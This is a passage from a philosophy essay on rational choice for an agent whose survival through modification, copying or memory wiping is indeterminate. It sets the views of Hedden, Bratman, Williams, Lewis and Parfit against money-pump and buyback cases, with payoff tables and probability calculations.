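Each bet has an expected value of zero by your opinions at the time, so the extra cent is enough to make you accept it, and you lose about $5 whatever happens. Hedden compares your earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each self does better by accepting the bets, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had refused. We don't usually call the prisoners irrational, and Hedden sees no reason to treat the two selves differently.

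The investment and the loan, offered to Alpha one after the other, fit this description if he reasons as a non-survivor at the first offer and as a survivor at the second. The first figure in each cell is the value to the earlier Alpha, and the second is the value to the later Alpha.

| | Signs the loan | Refuses the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the investment | +5, +5 | −10, +15 |
| Refuses the investment | +15, −10 | 0, 0 |

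Each Alpha does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get nothing, although signing both contracts would have given them 5 each.

The buyback fits the dilemma less well, because whether investing pays depends on what Alpha's later self does. An Alpha who reasons as a survivor would send the broker away if he knew that he would later cancel. He has failed to predict what he will do, like someone who buys theatre tickets without asking whether their partner will return them for half the price.

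Another difference is that Christensen's bettors disagree with each other about the weather, while Alpha has the same opinions at both offers. When the broker returns, Alpha knows what he did before and can avoid the determinate loss by keeping the contract, which his present state of mind also permits. A prisoner who cooperates makes a sacrifice by her own standards, but Alpha makes one by keeping the contract only if he chooses to reason as a non-survivor.

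Hedden could answer that this still assumes that Alpha ought to care about the whole series. He holds that the rational "ought" applies to decisions at an instant, because no one can carry out a series of acts without the cooperation of their later selves. He developed this idea in his thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012), where he used it against money-pump arguments. The idea is also a problem for a weaker rule than Restrictive, one that forbids investing and then cancelling without specifying which signature was wrong. DiGiovanni's recent blog post, *Against dynamic consistency*, uses Hedden's view to reject the general demand that an agent's choices at different times fit together.

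### The case for stable intentions

Michael Bratman draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with other people. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he discusses a version of Sartre's student who "shuffles" from deciding to stay with his mother to deciding to fight. The student governs himself at each moment, because he acts on a value that is his own and that he doesn't regard as outweighed. But he governs himself less fully over time, because his two choices aren't connected the way the steps of a plan are.

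Bratman considers defending this on the grounds that the function of intentions is to settle questions so that we can build on the answers. He finds the argument inconclusive, because someone could reply that an intention only has to settle a question while the agent thinks the reasons *strongly* favour the intention, and the student never thought that.

Bratman compares one person acting over time to people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, each adjusts to the other, and their detailed plans fit. Similarly, when you decide at lunchtime how to answer a question at an evening interview, you expect your intention to last until the evening and guide your answer, and in the evening you fill in the details to suit your earlier decision. On Bratman's account, your earlier and later selves are then acting together,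 in a partly metaphorical sense. He disagrees with McClennen's suggestion that they strike a bargain, because the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

Hedden's prisoners and Bratman's painters both model how a person's moments relate to each other. Alpha resembles the painters if he invests with the intention of leaving the riches for Omega. If he signs with no view about what he will do when the broker returns, a change of mind disrupts much less, and Bratman's argument is too weak to support Restrictive.

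A shuffler may also lack something valuable without being irrational. Bratman accepts that the link to rationality needs further argument, and he offers one in *Rational Planning Agency*. He argues that the practical benefits of planning don't fully explain why planning norms apply in a particular case, and that the conditions of self-government give those norms additional support. In earlier work on the stability of intentions, he defends only a limited version of the idea that we should judge acts by whether they follow from generally useful habits of sticking to plans, because he wants to avoid rule worship in reflective agents like us. He conjectures, though, that an unlimited version may suit the design of an AI planner with limited resources.

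Richard Holton defends stability by distinguishing between revising an intention and reconsidering it. It can be rational to carry out a resolution without reconsidering it, even if reconsidering would change your mind. This fits Alpha's case, because the broker brings him no news about the Cabinet, and a sensible person doesn't rethink a decision every time someone raises it. But this only gives Alpha a reason not to reconsider, so if he has already done so, he needs a different reason to keep the contract.

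Christine Korsgaard goes further, arguing in reply to Parfit that the unity of a person's life is practical. You have one body to act with, and almost everything worth doing takes time, so you can't act at all without identifying with the person who will continue what you start. If she is right, an Alpha who invests while regarding his later self as a stranger who may sell the contract has hardly decided to invest. A defender of Liberal can accept that we have to form intentions that depend on our later selves to carry them out, and still deny that dropping one is always a mistake.

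*Making Up One's Self* takes a position between the two sides. It holds that a commitment determines what you do only if you renew it when the time comes, by making the decision again from scratch. You can still coordinate with your later self, because you can expect to remain rational and so can predict what you will decide. Alpha cannot make this prediction. He can be sure of remaining rational, in the sense of following Caprice, and still have no idea whether he will keep the contract.

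### When values conflict

Moss's argument from torn agents relies on the premise that our views about people torn between incommensurable values should guide our views about people torn between interpretations of a decision. Williams agrees that the cases are alike, since he treats conflicts of value as indeterminacy about how much weight each value should get. But in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* he draws the opposite conclusion about later choices.

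He follows Ruth Chang, who holds that resolving a hard choice one way commits you to resolving similar choices the same way. His example is a donation that would do 20 units of good for the arts or 25 units for the homeless. If the arts get a weight *A* and the homeless get 1 − *A*, the arts are the better cause when 20*A* is greater than 25(1 − *A*), or when *A* is above about 0.56. If every value of *A* from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible, you may give to either charity. But only weights above about 0.56 support giving to the arts, so if you do that and later make a choice that requires a lower weight, your conduct as a whole is wrong on every admissible weighting.

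So the analogy can't settle the dispute between Liberal and Restrictive. Anyone who shares Chang's view of value conflicts will apply it to Alpha, and anyone who sympathises with the student on the train will extend that sympathy to Alpha. Chang's own argument for the commitment is a pump like the one in the law and music example, and a defender of Liberal will find it no more convincing than the buyback. Williams admits he has no immediate intuitions about it either way.

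Williams does, however, use the unease that follows an arbitrary judgement to explain why torn people waver. People who think they formed a belief unreliably keep wanting to reopen the question. They may also be reluctant to change their minds, because doing so would mean admitting that they acted wrongly before, a point Williams credits to Thomas Brouwer. This explains the student's second thoughts, and our sympathy with them, without implying that he may act on them whatever the consequences.

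The student also has more freedom than Alpha to choose differently later. If a range of weights is admissible, an early choice usually rules out only part of it, so he may be able to respond to a change in his mother's health without contradicting himself. Alpha has only two answers to choose from, so under Restrictive his first purchase leaves him no such freedom. Sympathy for a person with conflicting values therefore doesn't show that Restrictive is too harsh in general, though Restrictive may well be too harsh about survival.

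### Misfortune or fault

On Restrictive, an Alpha who loses 50 dollars to the broker went wrong when he cancelled. On Liberal, he made no mistake at either offer, and his loss is a misfortune, like that of the couple with the theatre tickets. The buyback leaves him 50 dollars poorer on both views, so showing that an agent is exploitable can't decide between them.

Calling the result of inconsistent choices a "misfortune" is less comfortable when someone else suffers it. In one of Williams's cases, Alpha can take a holiday now in return for hard labour that Omega will have to do later. This is fine if Alpha is Omega and repugnant if not. In another, Alpha will get some benefit whatever he does, but must choose who will work for it: Omega, or an unrelated person named Beta, whose labour would be half as hard and half as long. He should choose Omega if he is Omega, and Beta otherwise. Under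 Liberal, Alpha may take the holiday on the grounds that he is Omega, and then put Beta to work on the grounds that he is not. He has then determinately wronged someone, but it is indeterminate whether that person is Omega or Beta. A defender of time-slice rationality can say that two different people might have made these two choices, each with a defence, but Beta and Omega would have good reason to want Alpha to stick to one answer about whether he is Omega.

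The two views also differ on what a prudent agent should do beforehand. Suppose Alpha follows Randomize afresh at each offer, with the sharpenings evenly split, so that he has a one in four chance of investing and then cancelling. Before the broker's first offer, someone offers to sell him a guarantee that would turn the half refund into a full one. If his odds of cancelling stay the same, the guarantee saves him 5 utils a quarter of the time, whether or not he survives, so on Liberal he should pay up to 1.25 utils for it. An Alpha who follows Restrictive would never use the guarantee, so he should pay nothing for it, provided he can trust himself to keep to the rule.

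## Repeated modification and forking

So far, Alpha has made all his choices before stepping into the Cabinet. It is indeterminate whether he survives, but it is determinate that he made the choices and that any loss is his. We can't assume either of these last two things if some of the choices come afterwards, as they will for an agent that is repeatedly modified or copied. Williams doesn't discuss choices made both before and after the Cabinet, so the cases here are our applications of his rules and not published results.

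### A choice after the Cabinet

The buyback no longer works if the broker waits until Omega has come out of the Cabinet. Suppose Alpha has paid his 100 dollars and the broker then offers Omega 50 dollars to cancel the contract. Omega will determinately get the riches, so he can refuse without settling whether he is Alpha. He can make any other choice about his own future in the same way, as long as that future is determinately his. A selfish Omega faces the old problem again only if it will be indeterminate whether he survives some later event.

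Suppose that Omega is about to enter a second Cabinet, and call the person who comes out of it Zeta. On half of the sharpenings, one person goes through both Cabinets. On the other half, nobody survives either Cabinet, so Alpha, Omega and Zeta are three different people. Before the first Cabinet, Alpha can pay 10 for a contract that will pay Zeta 25. Between the two Cabinets, the broker offers Omega 5 to give up the contract. The table compares the results with never having dealt with the broker.

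| | One person throughout | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha buys, Omega keeps | +15 | Alpha −10, Omega 0, Zeta +25 |
| Alpha buys, Omega sells | −5 | Alpha −10, Omega +5, Zeta 0 |

Caprice permits Alpha to buy, because buying is best for him if he survives both Cabinets. It also permits Omega to sell, because selling is best for him if he doesn't survive the second. If Alpha buys and Omega sells, Alpha loses 5 on the survival sharpenings and 10 on the others, so he determinately loses. But it is indeterminate whether Omega loses, since he is 5 better off if he is someone else.

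### Who inherits the record

If Omega inherited the scoreboard, it would prevent this loss. When Alpha buys the contract, he removes the sharpenings on which he does not survive. Omega is Alpha on all the sharpenings that remain, so he seems bound by the scoreboard to keep the contract.

But Omega can dispute this. Restrictive, the rule that Moss rejects, only requires an agent to stay consistent with its *own* earlier acts. If Omega is Alpha, he bought the contract himself and may not sell it. If he isn't, he has no earlier acts, so the rule doesn't prevent him from selling. It is therefore indeterminate whether Restrictive forbids the sale. It would beg the question against Omega to reply that the purchase has already removed the sharpenings on which he is someone else, because that assumes Alpha's purchase limits what Omega may do.

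One could avoid the dispute by passing the record from whoever enters the Cabinet to whoever leaves it, whether or not they are the same person. This protects Alpha, but on half of the sharpenings it makes Omega keep to a stranger's arbitrary choice. Mind-making is another way to avoid the dispute. If the Cabinet leaves intact the belief that Alpha formed by buying the contract, Omega comes out believing that he is Alpha and keeps the contract because he expects to collect the money. But the protection then depends on which beliefs the Cabinet happens to erase.

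If Alpha rejects the contract, then on the remaining sharpenings Omega is someone else and has no reason to regard the record as his own. Even so, Alpha can't suffer a determinate loss, whatever Omega chooses. On these non-survival sharpenings, Alpha's life ends at the first Cabinet, so nothing Omega does can affect how well it went. Rejecting was the best choice for Alpha on these sharpenings, and no other series of choices would have been better for him on them.

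The look-back rule stops an agent from ending up with something determinately worse than what it turned down. Its verdict here also depends on whose welfare counts. If Omega sells the contract, Alpha is worse off on every sharpening than if he had rejected it, but Omega is worse off on only half of them. So the rule forbids the sale only if Omega applies it on Alpha's behalf.

Inheriting the record also matters when the Cabinets have different settings. Williams shows that, on Lewis's account, the share of sharpenings on which one survives equals the degree of connection if the minimum degrees required for survival are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose Alpha is connected to Omega to degree 0.7, and Omega will be connected to Zeta to degree 0.5. If Omega starts afresh under Randomize, he has a 50 per cent chance of acting as if he will survive the second Cabinet. If he inherits the record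 of an Alpha who invested, only minimums below 0.7 remain, so his chance is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If Alpha instead rejected, only minimums above 0.7 remain, so Omega's chance is zero.

### Whose loss is it?

In the buyback with two Cabinets, we could at least say that the loss was Alpha's. Sometimes nobody in particular has missed a gain. Suppose Alpha refuses the investment, which would have cost Alpha 10 before the first Cabinet and paid Omega 25. Omega then refuses the loan, which would have given him 15 before the second Cabinet and cost Zeta 25. If one person goes through both Cabinets, they have missed a gain of 5. If there are three people, signing both contracts would have left Alpha 10 worse off, Omega 40 better off and Zeta 25 worse off. These changes also add up to a gain of 5, but no one person would have received it.

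Alpha would have forgone a sure gain by refusing both offers if he had received them before the first Cabinet. Here the payments still add up to 5 on every sharpening, but if he and Omega had signed, Alpha would have been worse off on half of the sharpenings. The two refusals are a mistake only if we care about the total regardless of who gets it, and a selfish agent doesn't care about the total in that way.

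A determinate loss, in the sense that matters to Alpha, therefore requires a person who is worse off on every sharpening. Adding up the payments is not enough to show such a loss when different people might have made the choices. This partly supports comparing a person's earlier and later selves to a group that fails to coordinate, because on the non-survival sharpenings Alpha and Omega are two people, and neither has any reason to sacrifice anything for the other.

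### A hundred modifications

Suppose Alpha faces 100 modifications in a row. Exactly one of them ends his life and begins someone else's, but it is indeterminate which. There are 100 equally weighted sharpenings, one for each place where the break could come. Before each modification, the broker offers an investment that costs 10 and pays 25 immediately afterwards. Accepting amounts to treating that modification as one Alpha survives, and refusing amounts to treating it as the break.

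Suppose the same record passes through the whole series. The chance of accepting the first investment is 99/100. This removes one possible break, so the chance of accepting the next is 98/99, and so on. The chance of treating the first 50 modifications as survived is

99/100 × 98/99 × … × 50/51 = 1/2

These are the odds in Williams's forced-march sorites, with modifications in place of steps along the row of colour patches. In both cases, the chance of carrying on as before stays high for a long time and then drops sharply. An agent that has treated 96 modifications as survived has a 3/4 chance of treating the next one as survived too. If it does, its chances at the following two are 2/3 and 1/2. If it reaches the last modification, it has to treat that one as the break.

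The equal weights are a simplification. Williams says the same about his colour patches, and other weightings of the sharpenings would give other odds. For example, if one drastic modification had half the total weight, the agent would treat it as the break half the time.

The question of inheritance arises again once the agent refuses an investment. If it refuses the one before modification 50, the only remaining sharpening puts the break at that modification, so whoever inherits the record has to accept all 50 remaining investments. But on that sharpening, the next chooser is a new person, who might not be bound by the record. If that person starts a new record, half of the 100 possible breaks are still to come. The chance that someone will treat a second modification as the break is then one in two, though every sharpening contains only one break.

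### Why a mismatch isn't yet a loss

If the agent chooses at random each time without keeping a record, it has a 99 per cent chance of accepting each investment. It acts as if it would survive all of the first 50 modifications about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the shared record. Its choices across the series fit a sharpening only if it refuses exactly once.

| Number of refusals | Chance | Fits a sharpening |
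|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | No |
| One | 37% | Yes |
| Two or more | 26% | No |

So about 63 per cent of the time, the series isn't best on any sharpening. This happens to equal Alpha's chance of losing money at least once in a hundred rounds of the buyback if he survives on 99 per cent of the sharpenings. But a loss in the buyback is determinate, and here Alpha can't suffer a determinate loss.

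To see why, suppose he or a successor refuses at least once, and consider the sharpening that puts the break at the first refusal. On that sharpening, Alpha accepted every investment that paid him and refused the only one that would have paid somebody else. He couldn't have done better on that sharpening, so no other series is better for him on every sharpening. Any later refusals don't change this, since on this sharpening they affect only other people's money.

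If nobody ever refuses, then on every sharpening Alpha wastes 10 on the investment before the break. He could avoid this only by refusing at the right modification, and it is indeterminate which one that is. Refusing any of the first 99 investments would leave him 15 worse off if the break came later. Refusing only the last one would leave him 10 better off if the break came there and make no difference to him otherwise. So again, no other series is better for him on every sharpening.

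The same pattern of choices can be costly when they all concern one payment. Suppose the broker owes Alpha 100 dollars and is ready to pay him before the first modification. Before each modification, the broker unexpectedly offers an extra dollar to postpone the payment until after it. Postponing is best on every sharpening except the one that puts the break at that modification. An agent that chooses afresh each time has a 37 per cent chance of postponing all 100 times. If that happens, someone collects 200 dollars at the end, but on every sharpening the break has already come and that person isn't Alpha. Alpha therefore gets nothing, though he could have had 100 dollars at the start.

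This loss is determinate, even though each choice leading to it was favored on 99 of the 100 sharpenings. A shared record prevents it. After 99 postponements, the only remaining sharpening is the one on which the break comes at the last modification. On that sharpening the chooser is still Alpha, so he has to take the money. As in the case of two Cabinets, this works only if everyone along the way treats the record as their own.

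### Lewis and Parfit on dividing

Lewis would probably reject the assumption that there is only one break, at least if the modifications are gradual. He thinks a person is a collection of short-lived stages, as a train is a collection of cars. Each stage must be sufficiently connected to all the others, and the collection must include every stage that is sufficiently connected to all its members. If the connections fade over time, many such collections can overlap.

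The standard example is Methuselah, who lives for 969 years but whose memories and plans reach only 150 years in either direction. The stage that exists in his 500th year belongs to many people. Williams points out that if this stage makes a sacrifice for a stage 100 years later, the person who lives from year 475 to year 625 benefits, but the one who lives from year 400 to year 550 does not. A long series of modifications could likewise produce many overlapping people who all share the stage that makes the choice, rather than one person who stops and another who starts.

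Lewis applies the same theory to cases where one person seems to become two. In Williams's version, a faulty teleporter copies Scotty, and two people appear who are both fully connected to the Scotty who stepped in. On Lewis's theory, there were two people all along, Scotty One and Scotty Two, who shared their stages until the accident and had separate stages after it.

Parfit would deny that Scotty is identical with both, as he did for the divided brain. In *The indeterminacy of identity*, Parfit (1993) calls questions about identity in these cases "empty", though it may be most convenient to say that Scotty is neither of the two. *What Matters in Survival* adds that we can still say Scotty survives as each of them, if we use "survive" in a sense that doesn't imply identity.

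Parfit also objected that Lewis's theory comforts the wrong person. Suppose Scotty One dies soon after the accident, while Scotty Two lives for many years. According to Lewis, before the accident both have what matters, because the stage they share is connected to stages far in the future. But those later stages are all parts of Scotty Two, so if Scotty One wanted to survive, he didn't get what he wanted.

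Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that Scotty One couldn't have wanted exactly that. The shared stage does the thinking for both men, so it can't have a selfish desire on behalf of only one of them. The closest they can come to the ordinary wish to survive is a plural wish, either the weak wish that at least one of them survives or the strong wish that both do. Lewis thinks the weak wish is what matters. If it were the strong one, Scotty Two wouldn't have got what he wanted either, yet he lives on for years and clearly has what ordinarily matters in survival.

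He illustrates the difference with a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time and plays the latest recording into a new body if you die. On Lewis's theory, the fork happens at the recording. One person goes on to have a fatal accident and another wakes up in the new body. If you would be fairly satisfied with this insurance, you mainly have the weak wish.

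### A deal that benefits only one of the two

Williams thinks Lewis's reply to Parfit leaves a practical question open. Lewis took Parfit's challenge to be about the logic of identity, and met it by describing a relation between stages, one that can branch and come in degrees. But suppose a broker asks Scotty, before the accident, to give up 10 so that Scotty One will receive 15. If Scotty is selfish, he wants to know whether *he* will receive the 15. Telling him that his present stage is connected to the one that gets the money doesn't answer this.

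On Parfit's view, Scotty should accept whenever the benefit is larger than the cost, because he is fully connected to the person who will receive the money. Lewis can say the same if he treats concern for one's own future as concern for connected stages. But Williams asks what follows if Scotty cares strictly about identity. The word "I" in Scotty's thoughts could then refer to Scotty One or Scotty Two, and nothing favours either, so it is indeterminate which of them he is.

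The theories that disagreed about Alpha's confidence now give different advice:

- If Scotty's confidence has to match the share of sharpenings, he gives the 15 half weight. It is then worth 7.5 to him, so he refuses.
- If a claim is true whenever it is true on at least one sharpening, he should be fully confident that he is Scotty One and also fully confident that he is Scotty Two. He then gives the 15 full weight and accepts, as Parfit recommends.
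- Under Caprice, he may do either, since accepting is best if he is Scotty One and refusing is best if he is Scotty Two.

Only the middle answer makes concern for identity agree with Parfit about forking. But when psychological connection weakens by degrees, as in the Cabinet, Williams found that the two agree only if confidence matches the share. Reconciling them in both kinds of case therefore requires treating the two kinds of indeterminacy differently. Williams is willing to accept this because he doubts that indeterminacy calls for the same attitude everywhere, though he says he is agnostic about Parfit's starting point. An agent that is both modified and copied would also need a treatment of mixed cases.

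Lewis's point about shared thoughts also raises a problem for Caprice. The rule allows Scotty to choose as if he were Scotty One, but on Lewis's theory the same stage is also choosing for Scotty Two, who gives up 10 and receives nothing. If we extend the plural wishes from survival to money, a wish that at least one of them gains favors accepting the deal, and a wish that neither loses favors refusing it.

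### An investment for one copy and a loan for the other

Suppose now that Alpha divides into two copies, Left and Right, who will each enter their own Cabinet. Both Cabinets have the same setting. On half of the sharpenings each copy survives its own passage, and on the other half neither does. The broker offers Left the investment and Right the loan.

| | Each copy survives its Cabinet | Neither copy survives |
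|---|---|---|
| Left signs the investment | Left +15 | Left −10 |
| Right signs the loan | Right −10 | Right +15 |
| Total if both sign | +5 | +5 |

If the copies choose separately after the fork, each has an even chance of signing. A quarter of the time both refuse, and the pair misses a total gain of 5. To coordinate them, Alpha would have to settle before the fork whether people survive a passage at that setting. He could do this by buying or refusing an earlier contract that depended on the same question. Letting a coin decide wouldn't be enough, since Williams holds that this removes no sharpenings. If both copies inherit the record of that choice of contract, exactly one signs. Left signs the investment if Alpha chose as a survivor, and Right signs the loan if he didn't.

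Whether the copies inherit the record of the earlier choice again depends on who they are. On Lewis's theory, both copies made the choice, because both were present in the stages they share, so Restrictive binds both. If neither copy is Alpha, as Parfit finds it convenient to say, then neither made the choice, and a rule about one's own past acts binds neither. One could instead let the record follow psychological continuity, and then both copies would inherit it.

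Settling the question early leaves the pair's average total at 2.5 on every sharpening. With separate choices, the four possible results are +5, +15, −10 and 0, which average 2.5. With a shared record, only +15 and −10 remain, and these also average 2.5. Each copy signs half the time under either arrangement, so neither copy has a selfish reason to prefer one arrangement to the other.

When both refuse, they miss a combined gain of 5, but neither copy suffers a determinate loss. Signing would have made Left 15 better off if he survives and 10 worse off if he doesn't, and for Right it is the other way round. If both had signed, one of them would have been 10 worse off on every sharpening, though it is indeterminate which one. A person who cared equally about both copies before the fork might still regret the missing 5.

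That changes if the copies can trade. Suppose both sign, and Right immediately gives Left 12.50 out of the loan. Left has then paid 10 and received 12.50, while Right has received 15 and paid 12.50, so each is 2.50 better off before entering a Cabinet. They also agree that whoever comes out of Left's Cabinet will use the 25 from the investment to repay Right's loan. The later payments then cancel out, and each copy gains 2.50 whether or not it survives. If the only options are this package or nothing, both copies should take it.

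Suppose each copy can also sign its own contract and keep the proceeds. Caprice still permits both to join, because the package is best for Left if he doesn't survive and best for Right if he does. But if the broker lets each copy take either contract, though not both, the package is second best for each copy whether or not he survives. The investment alone is best for a copy that survives, and the loan alone is best for one that doesn't. Because Caprice bans compromise, it then forbids two selfish copies to join the package, even though joining would leave both determinately better off than refusing.

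### Erasing the record

Williams uses memory wipes to bring out Alpha's inconstancy, but they also remove the protection that the scoreboard gives him. Suppose Alpha invests in the original contract, and the broker then wipes his memory and offers him 50 dollars to cancel it. Alpha no longer knows how he got the contract. If the sharpenings are evenly split and he follows Randomize, his chance of investing and then cancelling is back to one in four.

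The wipe can destroy the record if we take the record to be a belief or disposition of Alpha's, but not if we take it to be a fact about which sharpenings approved his past acts. In the second case, Restrictive still forbids Alpha to cancel, but he has no way of knowing this.

Even without the memory, Alpha might learn that he chose to invest from a written record, such as his signature on the contract. If he is sure that he acts rationally, he can again use mind-making to rule out the non-survival sharpenings. The broker would therefore have to remove the record too, or make Alpha suspect that he had tossed a coin or received the contract as a gift.

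Wiping the agent's memory at each of the 100 modifications has a similar effect. The agent can't keep a running record, so its choices become independent random draws, and it has a 37 per cent chance of postponing the payment all 100 times. If it can tell how many modifications it has been through, it could avoid this with a settled habit, such as always treating modification 50 as the break. Two copies who shared such a habit could also coordinate without communicating. But Randomize doesn't allow the agent to have the same habit every time, so it would have to pick the number at random beforehand and store it where the wipes can't erase it.

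Being restored from a recording can feel just like having one's memory wiped, but the two differ on Lewis's theory. Suppose Leiber's company records Alpha's mind in the morning. Alpha buys the broker's contract at noon and dies in the afternoon, and that evening someone wakes up in a new body with no memory of the purchase. Because the fork happened in the morning, the person who wakes up never bought the contract. The buyer was the other person, and the two shared a single life until the fork.

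If the broker now offers this person 50 dollars to cancel before he enters the Cabinet, Restrictive lets him accept, but it would not let an Alpha who had bought the contract and lost his memory do the same. The two could be in exactly the same state of mind, so a defender of time-slice rationality would say that the same choices are rational for both. But only the Alpha would lose by cancelling. The restored person would gain 50 dollars, because somebody else paid for the contract.
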